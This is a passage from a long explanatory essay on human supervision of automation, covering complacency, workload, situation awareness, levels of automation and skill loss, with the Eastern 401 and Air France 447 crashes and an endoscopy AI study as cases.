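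Moray's objection applies to the 1993 experiment, which measured how many failures people detected, not how often they looked. Perhaps the people with a constant routine had correctly decided to spend their effort on tracking and fuel. But they couldn't calculate how often it was best to look, because nobody had told them how much a missed malfunction mattered compared with a poorly held target. A researcher would have to make up those values to calculate it.

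One reply is to build tasks with a known standard for how much checking is enough. In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey had people supervise a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed the system's faults. A known set of readings could confirm or refute each diagnosis, so the researchers could compare the readings each person called up with those needed. Most people checked too little. This method measures complacency separately from its consequences, because it detects too little checking even when the aid is right.

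It doesn't fully answer Moray, because checking everything is not necessarily the best amount of checking. If an aid is right 99 times in 100, skipping some checks may be sensible. But the best amount comes closer to checking everything when a mistake would be serious and a check takes little effort, as with an altimeter that takes a second to read.

An operator who weighs the effort of checking against the failures she has seen may settle on a level of checking that is reasonable for her but bad for everyone affected. If ten thousand operators each supervise a machine that fails once in ten thousand working years, almost none of them will ever see a failure, but about one will happen every year. Calling these operators complacent misdescribes the problem, because their own experience justifies looking away. A designer who relies on them to catch that one failure assumes they will check more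 often than they have reason to. The same problem arises when someone approves hundreds of harmless actions by an AI agent before it proposes a damaging one.

### Whether "complacency" explains anything

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) objected more radically in *Human factors and folk models*, where complacency was their main example of a folk model, an everyday notion that passes for a scientific one. They argued that a folk model replaces one label with another instead of breaking a large concept into parts that researchers can measure, that no evidence can refute it, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant for.

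The first two charges are easy to see in accident investigation. For example, pilots fail to notice that their aircraft is descending, and an investigator says they were complacent. When asked how he knows, he points out that they didn't notice the descent. His explanation adds nothing to the description of the accident. It also can't be proved wrong, because any crew that misses something can be called complacent. Dekker and Hollnagel proposed that researchers focus less on inferred states of mind and more on describing the characteristics of people's performance.

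Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008, mainly defending three related concepts that had drawn similar criticism: situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that these are more than names for bad results, because researchers can measure them through behaviour, physiology and people's own ratings, and these measurements sometimes change independently of performance. For example, two pilots may fly equally well while one of them is close to her limit. Measuring workload, unlike measuring performance, would then predict which pilot will make mistakes if the weather worsens.

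Complacency can meet the same test if researchers define it as too little checking and measure the checking. The 1993 experiment could have refuted the idea, since people with a constant routine might have detected just as many failures as the others, as they did in the single-task experiment. But the results can be stated without the word "complacency". People miss more of a machine's failures when they have other tasks to do and the machine behaves steadily. Dekker and Hollnagel asked for this kind of statement about performance, and both sides could accept it.

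Their criticism is still strong when "complacency" means a character flaw, or a state of mind that an investigator infers afterwards from the wreckage. Calling someone "complacent" also suggests that the remedy is to try harder, but Parasuraman and Manzey's own review found that instructions don't prevent automation bias.

### Eastern Air Lines Flight 401

On the night of 29 December 1972, an L-1011 with 176 people on board was approaching Miami when the green light for its nose wheel failed to come on. The crew broke off the landing, climbed to 2,000 feet and turned west over the Everglades to find out why. Eight minutes after they reported the problem, the aircraft flew into the swamp. The crash killed ninety-nine people, and two more died later of their injuries. Investigators found that both bulbs in the light had burned out.

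The NTSB, the US agency that investigates air crashes, reconstructed what happened in between in its *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc., L-1011, N310EA* (1973). The captain told the first officer to engage the autopilot, which at first probably held the plane at 2,000 feet. The first officer took the light assembly out and jammed it when he tried to put it back. The captain helped him and sent the flight engineer below the flight deck to look at the wheel.

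On this aircraft, a push of 15 or 20 pounds on the control wheel was enough to switch off the altitude hold. The autopilot stayed on and its lever did not move, but it now held the aircraft's pitch (the angle of its nose) instead of its height. No disconnect warning came on. The only signs were that one light on the panel in front of the pilots went out and the letters "ALT" disappeared from two others. The NTSB thought the captain might have leaned on the wheel as he turned to speak to the engineer. Wiener and Curry write that the autopilot had disengaged, but the NTSB concluded that it was working until the end, in a mode the crew had not intended.

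The aircraft lost 100 feet at that point, and about 30 seconds passed before anyone corrected it. Then, 160 seconds before the crash, one or both pilots began to reduce engine power. The NTSB believed they did this on purpose because the speed had gradually risen too high, and that they looked only at the airspeed because they assumed the autopilot was holding their altitude. With less power and the same pitch, the aircraft began to sink. A half-second chime sounded when it was 250 feet too low, but nobody mentions it on the voice recording. A controller who saw 900 feet on his radar asked how things were "comin' along" but did not mention the altitude. The first officer noticed the loss of altitude seven seconds before impact.

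As with the San Francisco crash, the vigilance decrement is a poor explanation, because the crew were busy and the descent took less than three minutes.

The crew failed to monitor their instruments for the last four minutes because the landing-gear light distracted them, as the NTSB noted in its statement of the probable cause. But the automation made it possible for everyone to be distracted at once. Without an autopilot, one of the pilots would have had to keep flying while the others dealt with the light.

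The crew also seems to have been complacent, because it checked the altitude too little by two standards. Nobody knows how often the altitude hold on an L-1011 dropped out, so we can't calculate the best rate of checking in Moray's sense. But a glance at the altimeter takes a second, and at 2,000 feet over dark ground an unnoticed descent is fatal within minutes, so no plausible failure rate would justify four minutes without a look. The NTSB applied a simpler standard, that one pilot should monitor the flight at all times, and the captain had not assigned anyone to do so. Pilots also testified that crews depended on the autopilot more than its designers had expected.

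It is unclear whether they did so because the autopilot was reliable. The best evidence that they did is the power reductions, which make sense only if the pilots assumed something else was holding their altitude. But the NTSB inferred that assumption from engine data, and no one states it on the voice recording. A crew absorbed in a jammed light might also have neglected an autopilot they distrusted.

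The evidence for poor feedback is firmer because it doesn't depend on what anyone was thinking. A light push changed what the autopilot was doing, almost nothing indicated the change, and the crew didn't know how little force it took. Eastern's rules had kept its pilots from flying in this mode, so they had little chance to learn. The NTSB nevertheless pointed out that the altimeters, the vertical speed indicators and the chime all gave correct information that should have alerted the crew.

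The three explanations are compatible. Parasuraman and Riley list both workload and the prominence of a machine's indicators among the factors that affect how well people monitor it, so inconspicuous feedback is one way overreliance causes harm. The light distracted the crew, the autopilot gave them reason to think they could spare the attention, and the weak signals did not draw it back.

The NTSB urged the FAA to speed up its rules on devices that warn a crew when the ground is close. Such a device can warn the crew regardless of why they aren't looking. Wiener and Curry report a dramatic fall in crashes into terrain after the United States required the device in 1974. They also describe a captain who set off the warning three times on one approach, crossed the start of the runway 61 knots too fast and ran off the far end.

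## When the task becomes too easy

The Eastern crew missed their descent because a jammed light took up their attention. A driver on a quiet motorway, with one system steering and another controlling her speed, has very little to attend to. Even so, Mark Young and Neville Stanton of the University of Southampton argued in the 1990s that she may have less attention available for an emergency than if she had been driving by hand.

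Mental workload is how much attention a task demands relative to how much a person has available. If driving by hand takes 60 units of attention and the driver has 100, her workload is 60 percent. Above 100 percent, she can't attend to everything the task requires. Underload is mental workload so low that performance suffers, so the claim that underload harms performance is true by definition. To find out whether people with little to do perform worse than busier people, researchers have to measure workload separately from performance.

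Automation doesn't always lower workload. Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, cite research suggesting that automated airliners can give pilots too little to do in cruise flight and too much during take-off and landing. They also point out that in many jobs, workload is excessive only in exceptional circumstances. The rest of the time, automation relieves people of work they could easily manage.

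### Measuring workload

One way to measure workload is to give people a second task and tell them to do it only when they have time. The more of it they get done, the less attention the main task presumably needs. In Young and Stanton's experiments, drivers compared pairs of rotated matchstick figures and answered with buttons on the indicator stalks. They chose this task because, like driving, it uses the eyes, spatial judgement and the hands. Christopher Wickens's theory is that people have separate supplies of attention for different kinds of task. If so, a spoken quiz might draw on attention that driving doesn't use, and the score would be a poor measure of driving's workload.

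The other measure is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, a questionnaire in which people rate a task after doing it. They rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, as well as their effort, frustration and how well they think they did. Young and Stanton took the plain average of the six ratings, which runs from 0 to 100. This average can fall because a driver's arms and feet are resting, even if she is thinking just as hard.

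The spare-task score is also ambiguous when a driver is supposed to be monitoring. It rises if monitoring needs little attention, but it also rises if she looks at the matchsticks instead of the road. In the second case the problem is complacency, and the score measures how much work she is doing rather than how much the job requires. This may partly reconcile underload with the finding by Grier and colleagues that vigilance takes effort, since monitoring may be tiring when done properly and very easy otherwise.

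### Four ways of following a car

In the experiment reported in *Automotive automation* (Young and Stanton, 1997), 30 people drove a simulator built from the front half of a Ford Orion, with a monitor showing the road. They were 25 years old on average and had held a licence for about seven years. After practising without automation for half an hour, each person made four ten-minute drives in random order, following a car at 70 miles an hour. They controlled everything themselves in one drive and used adaptive cruise control, automatic steering, or both in the other three.

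| Drive | Correct spare-task answers | NASA-TLX score |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 106 | 63.3 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 114 | 61.4 |
| Automatic steering | 179 | 35.4 |
| Both | 215 | 19.6 |

Because of technical problems, spare-task data were available for only 27 of the drivers. With both systems on, they answered about twice as many questions as in manual driving and rated their workload less than a third as high. On both measures, every difference between drives was statistically significant except the one between manual driving and cruise control. The two measures agreed fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.69.

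Automatic steering probably made more difference because keeping a car in its lane takes more work than holding a steady speed. Some drivers also said that cruise control forced them along at corners, where they would normally have adjusted their speed. Cruise control may therefore have added enough work on bends to offset the work it saved on straights.

Nobody in this experiment had to take over from a failed system, so the results show that automation made driving easier, but not that easier driving left people less able to cope with a failure. The many drivers described in the paper's abstract as unable to reclaim control after a failure took part in a different study. The paper ends with Parasuraman's question of whether engineers should automate what they can.

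### The drivers who collided

Stanton, Young and B. McCaulder ran that study in the same simulator. People followed a car along a straight road at a constant 50 miles an hour for two minutes at a time. They drove first by hand, then twice with adaptive cruise control. At a set point in the last drive, the car ahead braked and the cruise control failed to detect it. One-third of the drivers hit the car.

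The drivers also gave more correct spare-task answers with working cruise control than when driving by hand, so the researchers concluded that cruise control lowered workload. In *Taking the load off*, Young and Stanton (2004) acknowledged a flaw in this comparison. Everyone had done the manual drive first, so they had already practised with the matchstick figures before using cruise control. Young and Stanton thought this practice was the more likely reason for the higher scores. Their 1997 experiment doesn't have this flaw because it randomised the order.

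The correction helped explain why studies of cruise control and workload had disagreed, but other experiments had used a narrow range of driving conditions. Young and Stanton therefore ran two more, each with 12 experienced drivers, and balanced the order of the drives. In the first, people followed a car at a constant 70 miles an hour on a straight road. Cruise control did not raise their spare-task scores, although they rated their workload as lower with it. In the second, the road had bends, and the car ahead repeatedly braked to about 30 miles an hour and sped up again. Cruise control then raised the scores and lowered the workload ratings.

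Their explanation was that experienced drivers hold a steady speed without thinking about it, so a machine that does it for them frees no attention. Matching the speed of a car that keeps braking takes attention, which cruise control can free. Skill should therefore affect how much a driver gains from automation. *What's skill got to do with it?*, a chapter in a later book, describes an extension of their work that compared drivers at four skill levels. Skill had little effect on how drivers rated their workload, but spare-task scores showed an interaction between skill and automation.

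These results also weaken the link between the collisions and underload. The drivers in the collision study were following a car on a straight road at a constant speed, and cruise control later freed no measurable attention under very similar conditions. It therefore probably didn't make the drivers less busy as measured by the spare task, though they may have felt less busy.

It is also hard to know how many of the collisions to blame on automation, because Young and Stanton's 1997 account gives no collision rate for manual drivers when the car ahead braked in the same way. Following distance could matter too, since the average gap in their four-drive experiment was less than half as long with both systems on as in manual driving. If a cruise control that follows closely fails, the driver has less time to brake, however much attention she has.

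### Attention that shrinks to fit the task

Young and Stanton suggested in 1997 that a person's capacity for attention might shrink when a task demands little of it. They later developed this into malleable attentional resources theory. Earlier researchers had accepted that capacity could vary with age, mood or arousal, but applied experiments usually treated it as fixed during a task.

Suppose a driver has a full capacity of 100 units of attention, and coping with a sudden failure takes 80. If her capacity is fixed, she can cope whether she has been driving by hand or using automation. But if automated driving takes only 20 units and her capacity has shrunk to 70 in response, she can't cope with the failure. Another driver has been using 60 units to drive by hand and still has her full capacity of 100, so she can. The theory therefore predicts that people perform best at a moderate workload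 and worse when they have too little or too much to do.

The prediction depends on how quickly capacity grows back. If it takes several seconds, a driver could crash in the meantime, but if it grows back as soon as she needs it, the shrinkage would do no harm.

Shrinking capacity differs from the vigilance decrement, because a driver with too little capacity might see a failure immediately and still be unable to deal with it. The theory also differs from that of the psychologist Donald Norman, who argued that operators struggle because the automation gives them poor feedback, so better feedback should help. If Young and Stanton are right, even a well-informed driver could lack the attention to use what she knows.

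Another possibility is that people don't try hard enough. Work by Paula Desmond, Gerald Matthews and others suggested that people with an easy task may fail to raise their effort when they need to. Young and Stanton thought their theory was simpler because it did not require a separate concept of effort. That is a reason to test it first, but not evidence that it is right. One test would be to urge drivers, shortly before a failure, to concentrate. This should help more if they were making too little effort than if their capacity had shrunk and needed time to recover.

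Young and Stanton, in *Malleable attentional resources theory*, tested the idea in a 2002 simulator experiment with four levels of automation. They gave drivers a spare task as before, but also recorded their eye movements. This let them calculate what they called an attention ratio:

attention ratio = correct spare-task answers / time spent looking at the spare task

If a driver's capacity is fixed, automation might let her look at the matchstick figures for longer, but her number of correct answers per second of looking should stay about the same. If her capacity shrinks, that ratio should fall. A driver who gives 100 correct answers in 200 seconds of looking has a ratio of 0.5, while one who gives 200 in 500 seconds has a ratio of 0.4, even though she answers more questions in total. Young and Stanton found that the ratio fell as workload fell, which they took as evidence that capacity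 had shrunk.

The ratio could also fall without any change in capacity. A busy driver might glance at two figures, look back at the road and compare them in her head. The ratio counts her answer but not the time she spent thinking while she watched the road. With automation, she can keep looking at the figures while she thinks, so her ratio falls even if she works at the same speed. She may also take her time, since the researchers told people to answer when they could and did not set a pace.

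If the theory is correct, it also creates a problem for the spare-task measure. Researchers usually assume that the attention left for the spare task is a fixed total minus what the main task uses. In the example above, switching from manual to automated driving would raise spare attention from 40 units to 80 if capacity stayed at 100, but only to 50 if capacity shrank to 70. A researcher who assumed capacity was fixed would then conclude that automated driving took 50 units, when it took 20. Young and Stanton recognised this problem. Higher scores would still indicate an easier task, but not how much easier it was.

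The supporting evidence from eye movements came from normal driving, so it shows a change in attention but not what happens in an emergency. Young and Stanton acknowledged in *Attention and automation* that a link between underload and performance "has yet to be firmly established", and called for a structured study of how drivers take back control after a failure.

### Workload or expectations

Nilsson (1995) had already proposed a different explanation for drivers' mistakes in *Safety effects of adaptive cruise controls in critical traffic situations*. She compared people driving with and without cruise control in situations that exposed its limits. Drivers with cruise control had more collisions when they approached a stationary queue. Young and Stanton report that 80 percent of the collisions in that situation involved drivers with cruise control. Nilsson suggested that these drivers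 expected too much of the system or reacted out of habit. She did not think higher workload or lower alertness explained the result.

A driver who expects cruise control to stop for a queue will wait for it to brake. By the time she realises that it won't, she may be too close to stop. This can happen however much attention she has. It could also explain the collisions in the study by Stanton, Young and McCaulder, whose drivers had just finished a drive in which the cruise control worked. The fixed order of the drives gave them practice at the spare task, but it also gave them a reason to expect the cruise control to keep working.

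A later simulator study, *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (2015), supports Nilsson's view. Its 26 participants included both users and non-users of cruise control. Each encountered a stationary vehicle in their lane twice, once while driving by hand and once with cruise control. The risk of collision was higher with cruise control in both groups. Among the regular users, safety margins were strongly related to how well they understood what the system would do in that situation, while trust in the system had no effect on how people drove. The sample was small, and a correlation can't show that better understanding would have prevented a collision. But the result suggests that drivers' understanding of the system may matter, and a measure of workload would not capture that.

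The kind of failure also matters. Josef Nilsson, Strand and colleagues exposed 48 drivers to cruise control failures in a moving simulator. When the system braked too weakly, 43 percent of drivers collided, compared with 14 percent when it did not brake at all. This difference is hard to explain by how busy drivers were beforehand, since they were using cruise control in both cases. When the system braked weakly, drivers may have briefly believed it was dealing with the problem.

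In a study by de Winter, Stanton and colleagues, automation generally improved performance on a spare task and lowered people's ratings of physical demand and effort. Drivers still responded quickly to obvious events, such as a pedestrian crossing or the car ahead braking, but they often failed to react when the automation failed while their own car was moving slowly. The simpler explanation is that they saw the pedestrian but missed the failure. A general loss of attention should have slowed their response to the pedestrian too, unless braking for her took so little attention that they still had enough.

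Young and Stanton's own later work is more favourable to their theory. *Attention and automation* cites several simulator studies in which drivers performed worse with automation than by hand, generally with a lower workload. *I thought you were driving!*, another chapter in the later book, presents a comparison of how learners and experienced drivers responded to an automation failure as the culmination of their experiments on the theory. Young and Stanton's paper on braking also reports that skilled and unskilled drivers took much longer to react at two levels of automation than drivers did in earlier data from manual driving. But drivers in different studies may have faced different hazards, and Nilsson's explanation also predicts slow reactions. Evidence that attention shrinks would be stronger if a study measured each driver's attentional capacity just before a failure and found that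 those with the least coped worst, even when they all knew the system's limits equally well.

*Automation and the nature of driving*, a thesis from Lund University, found that drivers in a simulator responded more slowly with automation, as in earlier research. In a field test, however, drivers with cruise control on responded faster when another car cut in front of them. The thesis suggests that this may be because drivers on real roads can choose when to use the system. If they switch it on mainly in calm traffic, they may face easier situations than when they drive by hand. The field result shows that slower reactions in a simulator need not carry over to the road, but it doesn't prove that cruise control makes people quicker to react.

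## Losing track of the situation and losing skill

A driver with attention to spare may still handle a failure badly because she doesn't know what the traffic around her has been doing, or because she is out of practice at driving by hand. She can lose track of the traffic within minutes of looking away, but can catch up by looking again if she has time. Her skill fades over months or years, and she can't regain it during an emergency.

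Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Mica Endsley, the engineer who gave the idea its standard form, treats these as three levels. Her company, SA Technologies, uses the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg as an example of how awareness can fail. The crew may have set a descent of 3,300 feet a minute when they wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, which at approach speed is less than 1,000 feet a minute. A pilot who reads the number correctly but doesn't realise which kind of descent it sets has the first level of awareness but not the second, so she can't predict where the aircraft will be in a minute.

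A person is "out of the loop" when she no longer takes part in the cycle of reading a situation, choosing an action, carrying it out and seeing what happens. Her resulting difficulty in taking over is called the out-of-the-loop performance problem. It includes being slow to notice a failure and to work out what state the system is in.

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied this with a navigation task. They varied how much control people had when making decisions with an expert system, a program that recommends choices by applying stored rules. Some people decided everything themselves, some approved or vetoed the program's choices, and some left the decisions to it. Then the expert system failed, and everyone had to decide alone.

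When the automation failed, people took longer to decide in the conditions where their situation awareness had been low. Under full automation, they still knew the basic facts but understood less of what those facts meant. People who had kept some control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris considered several causes, including poor vigilance, complacency and changes in feedback, and concluded that the most likely was the shift from active to passive processing of information. Similarly, people remember words better when they come up with them than when they only read them.

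Awareness and decision speed fell together as automation increased, so the experiment can't show that one caused the other. It also measured a delay, which matters only when people have little time to respond. But the results suggested that designers could protect awareness by leaving some decisions to people, and researchers then needed a way to describe which ones.

### Stages and levels of automation

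In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed a scheme, still widely used, that divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. The level of automation is how much of the work a machine does at each stage. The table applies the scheme to an invented system that deals with ice on an aircraft.

| Stage | Lower level | Higher level |
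|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Shows all the sensor readings | Shows only the readings it selects |
| Analysing information | Warns that there may be ice | States whether the ice is on the wings or the tail |
| Deciding | Lists several possible responses | Chooses one response |
| Acting | Carries out one step when the pilot asks | Carries out the whole response |

The level of automation can differ between stages, so a machine might diagnose the ice on its own and leave the response entirely to the pilot. Parasuraman (2000), in *Designing automation for human use*, offered the scheme as a guide to which functions engineers should automate and how far. He proposed judging each design mainly by its effects on users' mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill.

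Researchers often combine stages and levels into a single "degree of automation". A machine has a higher degree if it does more at the same stage, or if it also takes over a later stage. This ranks many designs, but it doesn't measure how much they differ in degree. It also can't rank a machine that does nearly all of the analysis against one that does a little of the deciding.

An icing experiment by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder shows why the stage of automation matters. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes it as a test of two aids for pilots. One told them whether the ice was on the wings or the tail, and the other also recommended a response. Pilots made more correct decisions with either aid than without one, provided the information was right. When it was wrong, they did worse than with no aid, even though the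 feel of the aircraft contradicted the advice. Their performance fell further with the aid that recommended a response.

Manzey and his colleagues ran a similar comparison with 56 engineering students, who supervised much the same simulated life-support system as in the 2008 complacency study. Some students found and repaired faults by hand. Others had an aid that diagnosed the fault, an aid that also listed the necessary actions, or an aid that carried out the actions once the student approved. Students with an aid did better at the main task and their other tasks, and rated their workload lower. When they had to work manually again, problems appeared only among those who had used the most automated aid. But students showed complacency and automation bias with all three aids, so limiting the aid to diagnosis did not make them check it properly.

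An earlier experiment on a version of the same task had the opposite result. Bernd Lorenz and colleagues found that people recovered better from a complete failure after using an aid that acted on its own unless they vetoed it. These people had spent more time checking the aid's diagnoses, perhaps because it left them with fewer other things to do. The aid also gave them a fixed time to veto it, so time pressure differed between the groups and may explain part of the result.

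### The trade-off between routine work and failures

Experiments like these were small, and their results conflicted. In 2014, a meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Huiyang Li and Manzey combined 18 of them, each of which had compared at least two degrees of automation.

For each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by how well people did, then used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the two rankings agreed. Tau is 1 when the rankings match perfectly and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. They treated conditions as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant. The table gives the averages.

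| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Main task, automation working | 16 | +0.51 |
| Main task, by hand after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Other tasks, automation working | 8 | +0.29 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

As automation increased, people and machines together did better at routine work, but people did worse when the machine broke down. Researchers called this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

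The results for workload and awareness were less consistent. Rated workload fell with more automation in six experiments, rose in two and did not change in four. Awareness fell in five, rose in two and did not change in four. One of the two experiments in which awareness rose was Endsley's own, reported with David Kaber in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which tested intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep people involved. Automation can raise awareness if people use the time it frees to look around.

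These correlations show how regularly an effect appeared, not how large it was. A machine that slows recovery by half a second in every experiment could produce a correlation of −1. A large effect in a very small experiment might not reach statistical significance and would then count as zero.

Onnasch and her colleagues also looked separately at six experiments that compared aids for understanding a situation with aids that chose or carried out an action. The correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90 in these experiments. They concluded that the greatest risk comes when a machine begins to choose actions, and that people should keep some part in deciding and acting if recovery matters. The icing experiment fits this conclusion, but the correlation supports it less strongly than its size suggests, because only two of the six experiments appear to have measured manual performance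 after a breakdown. Both came from Manzey's group in Berlin.

In the meta-analysis, each increase in automation seemed to bring some benefit in routine work but make people handle failures somewhat worse. The best degree of automation therefore depends on how often the machine fails and how much harm a badly handled failure does. The results did not support the simple rule that a medium degree is best.

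### The automation conundrum

In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Endsley describes a related problem that she calls the "automation conundrum". She writes that as engineers add autonomy to a system and it becomes more reliable, its operators know less about the situation and are less likely to be able to take over when needed.

Better engineering can still improve the whole system, even if it makes the operator less likely to catch each failure. Suppose a machine fails 100 times a year and its operator catches 90 percent of the failures, leaving 10 uncorrected. Engineers then reduce the failures to 20 a year, and the operator catches only 60 percent of them. Only 8 failures now go uncorrected, although she is four times as likely to miss any one of them. If she had caught only 40 percent, 12 would have gone uncorrected, which is more than before the engineers' changes. A designer therefore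 needs to know how far the catch rate will fall, but the conundrum predicts only that it will fall.

Automation can make operators lose track of the situation for two reasons, which call for different remedies. Operators have less reason to check a reliable machine, as in the complacency experiments. They also have less to do when the machine acts on its own, so they may understand less even when they do check. A designer could keep a very reliable machine and still leave its operator some decisions to make.

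### Whether the trade-off appears in real work

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, doubt that the lumberjack effect applies to skilled people doing complex work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis had tested anyone other than students. One of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Together, the four showed little sign of the predicted effects.

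They also questioned whether degrees of automation describe real systems. Several airlines had written policies that arranged cockpit automation in a simple order of levels, but gave this up after some experience because pilots can switch on the autopilot, autothrottle and other features independently and in many combinations.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, then reported their own test, in which licensed operating crews worked through realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. A computerised procedure system gave them different amounts of help. Situation awareness rose with automation, contrary to the lumberjack effect. Workload and the crews' handling of failures showed none of the expected changes.

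Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) replied with five objections in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The first was that the automation had not failed. In each scenario, a valve in the plant would not close, but the procedure system kept working. A system that helps crews manage faults should help them with a stuck valve, whereas the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when that help disappears or is wrong.

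They also objected to the measure of awareness. Operators had to say which readings were important, but an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The more usual method is to freeze the simulation, blank the screens and ask people for current values. Their other objections were that eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference, that the study had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance in failures, and that Jamieson and Skraaning had given too little weight to the operators' own opinions. Operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased, which supported the lumberjack effect.

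Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). They stood by their conclusion and continued to warn designers that evidence for the effect in complex work was lacking.

The first objection is strong, because if the procedure system worked throughout, the study can't show how crews cope when it fails. The study does address another important question, whether more automation makes operators less alert to faults in the plant, and it found no sign of this. However, eight crews are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Every scenario also contained a stuck valve, so after the first one the crews had reason to expect another.

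Jamieson and Skraaning are right that the meta-analysis is mostly evidence about students. But their summary of the experiments with professionals lists only the pilots' benefit from the aid in routine use in the icing experiment, because the meta-analysis counted complete breakdowns of automation and not wrong advice. It omits that those pilots did worse when the aid's advice was wrong, and worse still when the wrong advice recommended an action. This pattern fits the lumberjack effect, and it appeared in trained people using a realistic simulator. Neither this single experiment nor the nuclear study can establish how common the pattern is.

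### What happens to skill

Bainbridge predicted in 1983 that skills would fade when people stopped using them. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested this in 2014 with 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots flew routine and unusual scenarios with different amounts of automation, while the researchers graded their flying and asked what they were thinking about.

Most of the pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even when they said they rarely practised. They made more frequent and more serious mistakes in the reasoning that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step in navigation, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

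This changes the usual picture of skill loss, in which pilots become clumsy at the controls. Pilots may keep their manual skills through long periods of disuse because they practise them so thoroughly early in their careers. Their reasoning skills may depend on following the flight mentally, which they can do while the autopilot is on but don't have to. If so, pilots could keep some of their skill by paying attention to what the automation is doing, without touching the controls.

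The study tested each pilot at one point in her career, so it couldn't measure decline directly. A pilot who navigated poorly without a map might never have been good at it. Wandering minds and poor reasoning might also have a common cause, such as low interest in the work.

Hand-flying skill can also decline without practice. In a study published in 2016, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly an instrument approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice mattered more than total experience. Casner's pilots may therefore have flown well enough for the scenarios he gave them, but less precisely than they once did.

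A 2025 study of four endoscopy centres in Poland, by Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues, provided more direct evidence of change over time. Endoscopists there use a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious areas on the screen. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

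Before the AI was introduced, endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the 648 patients they examined without it. The 6-percentage-point fall was statistically significant, even after adjustment for patients' age and sex. All the endoscopists were experienced, with more than 2,000 examinations each.

If AI caused this decline, skill can fade much faster than airline pilots' careers suggest. But the study can't establish that it did. The centres randomly assigned examinations to AI or no AI only after the system arrived, so the comparison with earlier months wasn't randomised. They also carried out far more examinations in the later period, about 1,380 compared with 795, so the endoscopists may have been hurried or tired. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only about 25 percent of patients, a smaller share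 than they had found without it at the start. This would be surprising if only their unaided performance had declined, and it suggests that the later patients may have had fewer adenomas or that working conditions had worsened. A comparison with similar centres that didn't adopt AI over the same months would help separate these explanations.

Even a real decline might reflect a change in attention rather than a loss of skill. An endoscopist used to the AI's coloured boxes may search the screen less thoroughly without them, but still be able to recognise every adenoma she looks at. She might correct that habit in a day, while a lost ability to recognise adenomas would probably take longer to rebuild. A test could separate the two by showing endoscopists still images, with the suspicious area already in the centre, before and after they start using AI.

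### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot and the automatic control of engine thrust disconnected. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were at the controls. The one flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

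The co-pilot made large control movements at an altitude where an aircraft needs gentle ones, and he kept pulling back when he needed to lower the nose. The most familiar explanation is lost skill, but the BEA, the French agency that investigated the crash, found that neither co-pilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed there, so they could hardly have lost those skills. This is closer to Bainbridge's worry about successors who never do the manual work than to the decline that Casner looked for.

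The crew also lost track of the situation. They could see that they were losing altitude, but they never identified the stall, and the captain couldn't make sense of what was happening when he returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. In Endsley's terms, they had the first level of awareness but not the second. It is less clear that automation had put them out of the loop beforehand, since they had been discussing the weather ahead and noticed the disconnection at once. Unlike the Eastern crew near Miami, who did not know they were descending, they became confused mostly after they took over.

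Some of the signals were misleading. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped while the aircraft was still stalled, because the measured airspeed was so low that the computers rejected the readings the warning depended on. When the co-pilot briefly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning resumed. Lowering the nose therefore seemed to cause the stall and raising it seemed to end it, although lowering it was the correct action. Guidance bars on the pilots' displays also vanished and reappeared, at times indicating that they should raise the nose.

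These signals help explain why the crew didn't recover, but they explain less well how the accident began. The co-pilot first pulled back within seconds of the disconnection, before the stall warning had behaved oddly. His early movements are consistent with a lack of training and the surprise of having to fly without a reliable airspeed reading. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar Airbuses and kept control. The blocked tubes cleared within about a minute, and the aircraft would probably have stayed in safe flight if the co-pilot had kept its pitch and engine power close to what they were when the autopilot disconnected.

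## Taking back control after a failure

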